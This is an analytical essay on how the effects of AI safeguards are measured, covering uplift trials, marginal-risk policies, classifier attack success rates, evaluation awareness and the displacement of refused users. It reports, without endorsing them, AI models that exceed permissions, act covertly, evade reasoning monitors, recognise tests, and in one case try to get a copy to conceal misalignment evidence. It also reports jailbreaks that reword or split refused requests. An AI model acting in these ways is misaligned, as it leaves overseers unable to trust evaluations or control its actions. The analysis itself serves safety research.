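| Help available | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
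| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six other biologists who had only the internet. It had 35% fewer critical failures than the group using Opus 4.6, the model just before it, but only 23% fewer than the group using the older Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, the participants were different people, and with ten people in each model's group, chance could account for much of the difference. Researchers can rerun a written test on an old model at any time, but they have to recruit new people to repeat a trial like this one, so comparisons between models usually mix the models' abilities with differences between the groups.

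In the last row, Mythos Preview did about as well alone as biologists did with its help, although five runs are too few to be sure. If that holds for later models, developers could estimate T for each release by running the model alone, without recruiting anyone. They would still need human participants to estimate C, the result without the model.

Anthropic decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. This threshold doesn't depend on any other model, so small improvements from one model to the next can't add up to a large one unnoticed. An average of 4.3 is still far from meeting it. But an absolute threshold doesn't measure uplift. If biologists with only the internet averaged 1.5 critical failures, a group with a useless model would meet the threshold too.

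In another trial in the card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. One of Anthropic's conditions for a notable result was that it be "distinguishable from prior model generations". This condition could miss gradual improvement in the plans, since each model might be hard to tell from the last. It didn't decide the outcome, because graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

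Human experts can also serve as a reference point. Since 2018, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 people a task in designing RNA sequences. On average, Mythos Preview beat at least three-quarters of them, but not the best. Some of those people presumably took the test before capable chatbots existed, so their scores can serve as controls without anyone having to agree to give up AI.

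Old human scores are a useful baseline only if the model gets comparable time and resources. Outside reviewers raised this point about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged unable to replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. The human participants had two to three hours for the RNA task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Based on costs, the reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

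The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the public evidence. They were more concerned that it depended on the judgement of a few people (only three experts assessed chemical weapons) and that nobody outside the company had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. A written judgement that a model is "no better than a specialist" is harder to check than a score, because a reader can't tell which specialist the expert had in mind.

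### When every company can point to another

Much of the debate over reference points is about whether to judge a model by its marginal risk. The case for doing so is that if attackers will use the best tool they can get, a new model helps them only to the extent that it is better than what they can already get. Withholding a model that is no better would protect nobody and would deprive other users of its benefits.

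Anthropic's policy gives the further reason that if a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

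The trouble is that two companies can use the same argument about each other. Suppose companies A and B each offer an equally capable model without safeguards, and either model raises the number of successful attacks per 1,000 attempts from 100 to 161:

| Models available | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Only A's | 161 |
| Only B's | 161 |
| Both | 161 |

If either A or B withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other company's and nothing changes. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together account for 61 extra successes. The companies could also reach this point in small steps, by taking turns releasing a model 10% more helpful to attackers than the best one already public.

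Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A can withdraw only its own model, so the zero is relevant to A. A government that could restrict both models needs to know about the 61. A also needs to know about the 61 if its decision would influence B's, which is likely in an industry where companies copy each other's policies.

The zero also depends on B's model staying available and unprotected. If B's model runs on B's own servers, B could add a filter next month, and attackers would then use A's model. A's argument is much stronger if people have already downloaded B's model, because nobody can take it back. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis seems to reflect this distinction, since it refers only to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

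### Clauses about rivals' releases

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the safeguards a model needs can depend partly on what other developers release. When OpenAI's internal reviewers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

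Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The clause's wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework that summer, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

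If two companies both follow this rule, the last condition prevents either from using the other's safeguards to justify dropping below the weaker one's starting point. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stops 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 65%, but the rival couldn't then use that as a reason to drop below 60%, because it would have to stay above OpenAI.

But a third developer with no filter and no such rule would remove that floor, and both companies could then weaken their filters almost completely. The condition about overall risk might not stop them, because once an unprotected model is available, weakening the filter on a similar model adds little risk, and each of a series of small reductions could pass. The rule also compares safeguards rather than the danger that remains, so a much more capable model with a slightly better filter could still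 do more harm than the rival's.

Anthropic puts more weight on disclosure in its rules. For each kind of threat, it must publish an assessment of the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk "even if our marginal contribution to overall ecosystem risk may be relatively limited". If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

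GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that reporting both kinds of risk lets Anthropic signal when it thinks the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. This improves on reporting marginal risk alone, because A and B would have to publish the 61 alongside their two zeros, but it doesn't oblige either of them to stop.

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if necessary. The second commitment no longer applies if even one of these competitors can't make the argument, although Anthropic adds that it might still pause in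 other circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee, says that earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, so the new policy makes an old exception more explicit.

Both companies would need to know how good their rivals' safeguards are. OpenAI's reviewers rely on public evidence, and Anthropic promises only to make its best efforts to assess its competitors. If a rival reports that its filter stops 95% of attacks, it may have tested easier attacks than OpenAI did, so OpenAI could misjudge which filter is stronger.

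## Measuring what a safeguard adds

A claim that a filter stops 95% of attacks usually comes from a before-and-after test. Testers take a model without the filter, collect attempts to get prohibited output from it, and count how many succeed. Then they run the same attempts with the filter on. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. If it is U without the safeguard and P with it, then

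reduction in successful attacks = (U − P) / U

U is the baseline, and a tester can observe it by turning the filter off. But the tester still has to choose the unprotected model and the attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate examples of both, then trained two classifiers on those examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

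The researchers then tested the system with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were on, a 95% reduction.

The classifiers' effect, a cut of about 95% in successful attacks, is easy to confuse with the share of attempts that the guarded system refused, which was also about 95%. The figures are close here only because Claude alone refused so few attempts. If Claude alone had refused 90%, a guarded system that let through 4.4% would still refuse over 95%, but the classifiers would have cut successful attacks by only 56%. A developer that reports only the guarded system's refusal rate leaves out the baseline needed to calculate the classifiers' effect.

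### Choosing the attempts

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of attempts written by human testers, with quite different results:

| Version of Claude | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Relative to the model with safety training, the two classifiers together cut the rate of successful attacks by 96%, close to the 95% in the automated test. But the rate fell by only 13.5 percentage points, compared with almost 82 in that test.

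The researchers built the automated set by discarding attempts that failed even on a model without safety training. The human testers wrote their attempts to get past an earlier set of classifiers. In doing so, they often changed what a question meant, which is probably why even the model without safety training seldom gave them a harmful answer.

Excluding attempts that would fail even without a safeguard changes the absolute difference in success rates much more than the percentage reduction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed without a filter and 10 of those still succeed with it. The success rate falls from 20% to 1%. If testers exclude the 800 attempts that failed without the filter, the rate falls from 100% to 5%. The percentage reduction is 95% in both cases, but the absolute difference grows from 19 to 95 percentage points.

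The percentage is less robust when attempts vary in how well the filter handles them. Imagine a filter that stops 99% of attacks resembling its training data and 40% of new kinds of attack, all of which would succeed without it:

| Share of attempts that are new kinds | Success rate with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 30.5% | 69.5% |

The filter is the same in every row. A developer who tested it honestly on mostly familiar attacks would report the result in the top row, but attackers would soon shift towards the conditions in the bottom row.

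Sharma and colleagues partly guarded against this by holding out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers. This is much better than testing on attacks the classifiers have already seen, but the set is still fixed, and defences that looked strong on fixed tests have often failed against testers who could study them and adapt.

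The choice of unprotected model also affects what counts as a success. The researchers measured how much of the harmful detail in answers from a model without safety training also appeared in each reply. To succeed in the automated test, a reply had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in those answers and meet other conditions, while the human testers needed half the detail. A lower threshold raises both U and P, but not necessarily in proportion, because a filter that cuts replies short may let through many partial answers and few complete ones.

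### Refusals and determined attackers

Before the automated test, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives.

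However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A filter that refused 44% of messages at random would stop 44% of attacks without recognising any of them, so a filter's refusal rate on harmless requests is another baseline for judging how well it detects harmful ones. The prototype stopped far more attacks than that, but it refused so many harmless requests that few people would want to use it.

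The later version, which cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, was much cheaper to run, though it still added 23.7% to computing costs. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% a few lines apart, so a reader could easily take them as results for one system, but the bounty hunters had not attacked the later version.

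In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

A safety decision depends on what attackers can eventually do, but attack success rates measure success per attempt. One universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats can therefore matter even though the rate per attempt is tiny. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. For that person, the filter reduces the chance of success by much closer to 40% than 95%.

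A single answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, so a filter could prevent a larger share of complete plans than of single answers. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker needs help with several steps in a row and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the same rate as their most successful tester. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are no longer independent once someone finds a universal jailbreak, which is why Anthropic offered money for those in particular.

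Attacking the public demo was in some ways easier than carrying out a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as people found them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that Anthropic describes as more robust, with a much lower refusal rate. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%, and testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. Participants in the 2025 demo spent more than twice as many hours and found the universal jailbreak only near the end.

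The vendor's figures also show how much an improvement depends on the predecessor:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Rate at which testers found serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.01871 |
| Intermediate design | 150 | 0.00885 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.00505 |

The advertised 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the intermediate design. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Using the intermediate design as the baseline also makes the gain in robustness look smaller. Testers found serious weaknesses in the new system 43% less often than in the intermediate design, and 73% less often than in the previous generation. Someone deciding whether to replace the previous generation's filters would want them as the baseline for both measures.

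### When two safeguards stop the same request

Most models have several safeguards at once, so the measured effect of one depends on the others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. OpenAI let the biosecurity nonprofit test the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA:

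| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Safety training only, original version | 2.1% |
| Safety training only, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards | 100% |

Switching on the production safeguards added almost 98 percentage points with the original version but nothing with the updated version, because the updated model already refused every request without them. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect of the same filters on different versions, so a developer could make the filters look essential or redundant by reporting only one.

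A measured benefit of zero would be a poor reason to remove the filters. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may disable them for trusted customers, so it is useful for the model to refuse on its own too. Likewise, the filters are useful if an attacker gets past the model's training. If each layer independently missed 5% of requests, both together would miss 0.25%. A test can show the benefit of a second layer only if it is hard enough to defeat the first, and this test was not hard enough.

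The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of the harm. In some cases the original version swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio reasonably counted this as a failure to refuse, since the user could apply the same help to the dangerous sequence, but it probably carried less direct risk than full compliance.

OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the 2.1% result. The rise from 2.1% to 100% in about a week shows that the company could fix the problem on that benchmark. It is weaker evidence of how the updated version handles other dangerous requests, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed.

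### Models that recognise a test

Filters have to withstand people who know they are attacking a model. Training meant to stop a model from misbehaving on its own raises another difficulty, because the model may recognise that it is being tested, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. OpenAI treats evaluation awareness as part of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given.

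In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

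The researchers noticed that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers then checked whether this awareness had a causal effect, and found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the fall in covert actions.

A simple formula helps to judge how large that part could be. Let s be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, a its rate of covert action in those runs, and u its rate in the rest. Then

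observed rate = s·a + (1 − s)·u

Suppose the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, so a is zero. The observed rate fell by 97%. If the training had changed only awareness, the share of runs in which the model didn't recognise the test would have had to fall by 97% too, for example from 65% to 2%. A change that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. But suppose that share fell from 60% to 30%. The rate of covert action in those runs would then have fallen from about 21.7% to 1.3%. The training would still account for most of the reduction, but the remaining rate in those runs would be over three times the reported 0.4%, which matters if the model does millions of tasks.

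This calculation depends on knowing when a model recognises a test, which researchers mostly infer from what the model writes. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning as training continues.

Newer models have made the problem more pressing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The company based the test on a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

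According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Those samples come from Apollo's own tests, so the figure can't simply be inserted into the formula. If it did apply, awareness that the model wrote down could not explain the zero, because the model would also have behaved well in the other 58.9% of cases, though unwritten awareness still could. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

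Comparison was harder still with the next model. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems to become harder.

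The formula partly supports his view. Suppose two models each misbehave in 3% of tests, and neither does so when it recognises a test. If the older model recognises 40% of the tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the others. If the newer one recognises 70%, it misbehaves in 10% of the others, which is twice as often. But more signs of awareness need not mean more awareness, because a model that wrote down more of its suspicions would show more signs without behaving any differently.

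In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models displayed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. On METR's view, a very good test score may count against a model, as a bad one does. Tests can still be useful, but a fall in observed misbehaviour needs support from evidence that the model's ability to recognise tests can't easily distort, such as monitoring of real work inside the company, which METR considers essential.

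Researchers can also try to change awareness directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated several tests of its behaviour, including tests for deception. This mainly changes whether the model thinks it is in a test, while keeping the model and scenario the same, so it comes closer to measuring u. But suppression can also damage a model's abilities, which might itself make the model misbehave more or less. Anthropic's biology knowledge test under the same suppression could help detect such damage.

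### What would have improved anyway

The fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's test occurred between two generations of models, so it reflects everything that changed between them. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained differently. It may have stayed within its permissions because of new safety training, or because it better understood what the user had authorised. If greater capability alone would have produced the same result, the safety training added nothing on that test.

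When deforestation was falling across the Amazon, it was hard to tell how much Brazilian forest projects had added to the decline. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks have a similar problem. The researchers combined models' results on general tests into a capability score, then checked how closely safety scores followed it across dozens of models. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general capabilities and the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present general capability gains as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing.

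The correlation between capability and safety scores could be used to set a better baseline. Suppose that among other models, each 10-point rise in capability goes with a 4-point rise on a safety benchmark. A developer's new model is 20 points more capable than the old one and scores 10 points higher on the benchmark. The trend alone would predict a rise of 8 points, so only 2 of the 10 points are additional.

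That estimate can be too harsh because other developers were also adding safety training to their newer and more capable models, so the trend includes the effect of their safeguards. Against this baseline, a developer whose safeguards work as well as everyone else's appears to have achieved nothing. The comparison is useful for judging who is ahead of the field, but it doesn't estimate how a model would behave without safety training.

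When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a company has a weaker claim that its safety work caused the improvement. The benchmark may still measure something important. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerously wrong answers about medicines, for example, patients benefit whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't show that progress will continue without effort.

Some risks grow with capability, so keeping a risk score flat can be an achievement. If the trend predicts that a new model will give eight points more help with dangerous biology, a developer that holds the score steady may have prevented the whole increase. Readers who look only for a change in the score would give the developer no credit.

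Recent releases show why developers can't count on capability to improve safety. Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic found about the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour in both, and the newer model was better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model respond to risky requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. In SecureBio's test, the original GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests without the classifiers, while earlier pre-release versions of OpenAI's models had refused all of them. These few comparisons don't overturn a correlation across dozens of models, but they suggest that a trend from 2024 would be a poor baseline for a 2026 model's refusals or monitorability.

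### Training a twin without the safeguard

A developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing two models that differ only in the safeguard. This is easy for a filter, as SecureBio's tests show. But nobody can switch off a safeguard built into training, so someone has to train a second model without it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured the effect of a safeguard that filters the text a model learns from. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). For some of them, they first removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The models trained on unfiltered text were the baseline. All the models had the same design and training method, so general progress in AI could not explain a difference between them.

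Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge, a test that matters for models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

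Twins are a much stronger baseline than a previous model, but they still differ in ways the researchers don't intend. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same text would not score exactly the same. Researchers need several models or repeated runs to learn how large a gap chance can produce, just as they use placebo tests for forests. Filtering may also remove harmless biology that resembles the dangerous kind, so the comparison measures the effect of the filter, including its mistakes, rather than the effect of removing only dangerous knowledge.

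Cost limits the method more severely. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and few companies would train a frontier model twice just to measure one safeguard. They could train small twins instead, but the result might not carry over, because larger models may work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. A series of twins of increasing size would at least show whether the gap shrinks as the models grow.

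Even when two models differ only in the safeguard, a laboratory test gives both the same questions, whereas in real use people choose their tools and adapt to what they find. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A test without search would therefore overstate the protection against people who have it. We also can't learn much about real-world harm from the difference between the two models, because that harm depends partly on which other models attackers can get.

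## Displacement, reversal and double counting

Suppose a conservation project pays guards to keep loggers out of a forest, and the loggers move to the next valley. The project's forest loses fewer trees, but the logging next door cancels much of the benefit to the atmosphere. People in carbon markets call this displacement "leakage". It can also happen through prices. If protecting a large forest makes timber scarcer and more expensive, companies unconnected to the project may cut more trees elsewhere.

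Someone refused by one chatbot can likewise try another, which an attack success rate measured on a single model can't show. If every blocked attempt would otherwise have succeeded, then

net effect = blocked attempts × (1 − share that succeed elsewhere)

In an invented example, a developer blocks 100 attempts to write malicious software, and 70 of them succeed with other models. The developer logs 100 blocked attempts, but successful attempts fall by only 30. Comparing the developer with a rival can mislead even more. If each company's model used to help with 100 attacks a month, the developer's now helps with none and the rival's with 170. The developer could truthfully report 170 fewer attacks than its rival.

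A tally of refusals can overstate prevented harm, because a refused user may get help from the same chatbot minutes later by rewording the request or splitting it up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes examples of both. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to Chinese police, but after the user reworded the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

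Businesses can also supply what a model refuses to, much as timber companies respond to a shortage. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus in potentially dangerous ways. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked being blocked, and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

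Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days. The developer then added a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, so it is unclear how much harm even a complete block would have prevented.

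### How good the alternatives are

The share that succeed elsewhere depends largely on how good the other models are. Open-weight models matter most, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that, on its index of general ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimates the gap at four to seven months.

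A filter's net effect can therefore shrink while the filter itself works as well as ever. Imagine that a new model can do a dangerous task that no earlier model could, and that its filter blocks 100 attempts every month:

| Months after release | Attempts that succeed elsewhere | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 7 | 80 | 20 |

A task that older models already do well, such as writing fake social media comments, would start near the bottom row.

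The gap also depends partly on the safeguards of every leading company. Before the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released its open-weight model GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills by training on Fable's answers. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt, so the researchers switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. GLM-5.3 became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Fable's safeguards may still have kept GLM-5.3 from being better, but nobody can compare it with a version trained on Fable's answers.

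Pushing someone onto a weaker model can be worth a lot. Anthropic found a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Its filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help with analysis and study design. Let h be the harm from a success elsewhere, as a share of the harm the blocked model would have enabled. Then

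net effect = blocked attempts × (1 − share that succeed elsewhere × h)

If the 70 displaced attempts in the first example do half as much harm, the filter prevents the equivalent of 65 attacks instead of 30. Anthropic's estimate of the researcher's uplift, though, is a judgement by its own staff, made without a control group.

### Safeguards that lapse

A forest that stores carbon can later burn and release it. Carbon markets insure against such reversals with buffer pools. Each project puts some of its credits into a shared reserve that nobody can sell. When a fire releases carbon, the certifier cancels a matching number of reserved credits.

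Suppose 20 forest projects earn 100,000 credits each and contribute 15% of them to a shared pool. The pool then holds 300,000 credits, enough to cover the total loss of three projects. That is enough if fires are rare and unrelated, but a single drought could lead to fires that burn five of the forests in one summer. The credits in the pool also have to be sound. If worthless credits were cancelled to cover sound ones from a burned forest, the accounts would balance but the atmosphere would still have more carbon.

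AI safeguards can weaken from one model to the next, as SecureBio found when it tested the original GPT-6.2 Astra without its filters. A safeguard may also cover only some of the ways people can access a model.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described the company's efforts to help Claude answer questions about candidates and about when, where and how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's.

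Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, either the safeguards were missing there too or they didn't help much with these questions. Even if Anthropic is right, people using apps built on the developer interface may get the same unprotected answers.

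If a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests on a website but is missing from a developer interface that receives 20% of all dangerous requests, it stops 76% overall. If attackers notice and send half of their requests through the interface, it stops 47.5%. The biology platform similarly hid its traffic by using a service that stored no conversations. A filter can still work on such a service, but investigators have no records to search.

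A lapsed safeguard doesn't necessarily undo its past benefits, as a forest fire does when it releases carbon already counted as saved. A would-be attacker who gave up last year doesn't try again when a filter fails. One who was merely waiting does, and in that case the filter only delayed the harm. A buffer pool works for carbon because one tonne of carbon dioxide can make up for another. A developer can't use one to insure against the worst failures, because preventing extra scams doesn't make up for a pandemic.

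### Several claims to one prevented attack

Double counting in carbon markets occurs when, for example, a company counts a reduction towards its climate pledge and the country where it happened counts the same reduction towards a national target. In *Partial Additionality*, Newlin and Moffa (2025) raise the related problem that a solar farm may get most of its money from selling electricity and only a little from credits, yet earn credits for all of its emissions reductions. They propose a discount for such projects.

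The discount does not measure additionality, although it seems fair. If the farm needed income from both the credits and the electricity sales, losing either would have prevented the whole reduction, so those who provided each source can truthfully claim 100% of it.

With AI safeguards, the more common problem is that either of two contributors might have been enough on its own. Suppose 100 people a year try to obtain dangerous DNA with a chatbot's help. The developer's filter stops 80% of them, and a company that screens DNA orders independently stops 80% of those who get past the filter, so together they stop 96.

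| How to credit each safeguard | Filter | Screening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop alone | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| What it adds to the other | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Average of the two | 48 | 48 | 96 |

A regulator that required the screening could also claim the screening's 80, which would bring the total in the first row to 240 prevented attempts out of 100. The averages add up correctly, and economists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide credit among contributors. But someone deciding whether to remove the filter needs the 16. Displacement adds to the double counting, because a person refused by three chatbots and then by a DNA company may appear in four organisations' statistics.

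OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which credit is hard to assign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

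The campaign got almost no attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal may have weakened the campaign. Social media companies may also have stopped it, since the user reported that they removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Or the campaign may have been unpersuasive. OpenAI sensibly doesn't take credit for the campaign's failure.

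### What account bans establish

OpenAI knows that this campaign continued after the ban, but only because the user came back. Usually a developer bans the accounts it finds and can no longer track their owners. A developer's threat reports are good evidence that people misused its model and that it noticed, because investigators can read the conversations and sometimes match them to posts or websites. The reports are much weaker evidence of what the bans prevented. Anthropic writes that its view of influence operations "ends once it's live" and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other companies.

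The number of bans is hard to interpret by itself. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one person or company can use many accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more misuse or the same people opening more accounts.

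In its cases on conventional weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation". But one of those actors, a missile group in Yemen, had already built simulation software that ran without Claude, so the ban may have ended the group's use of Claude without ending its weapons programme.
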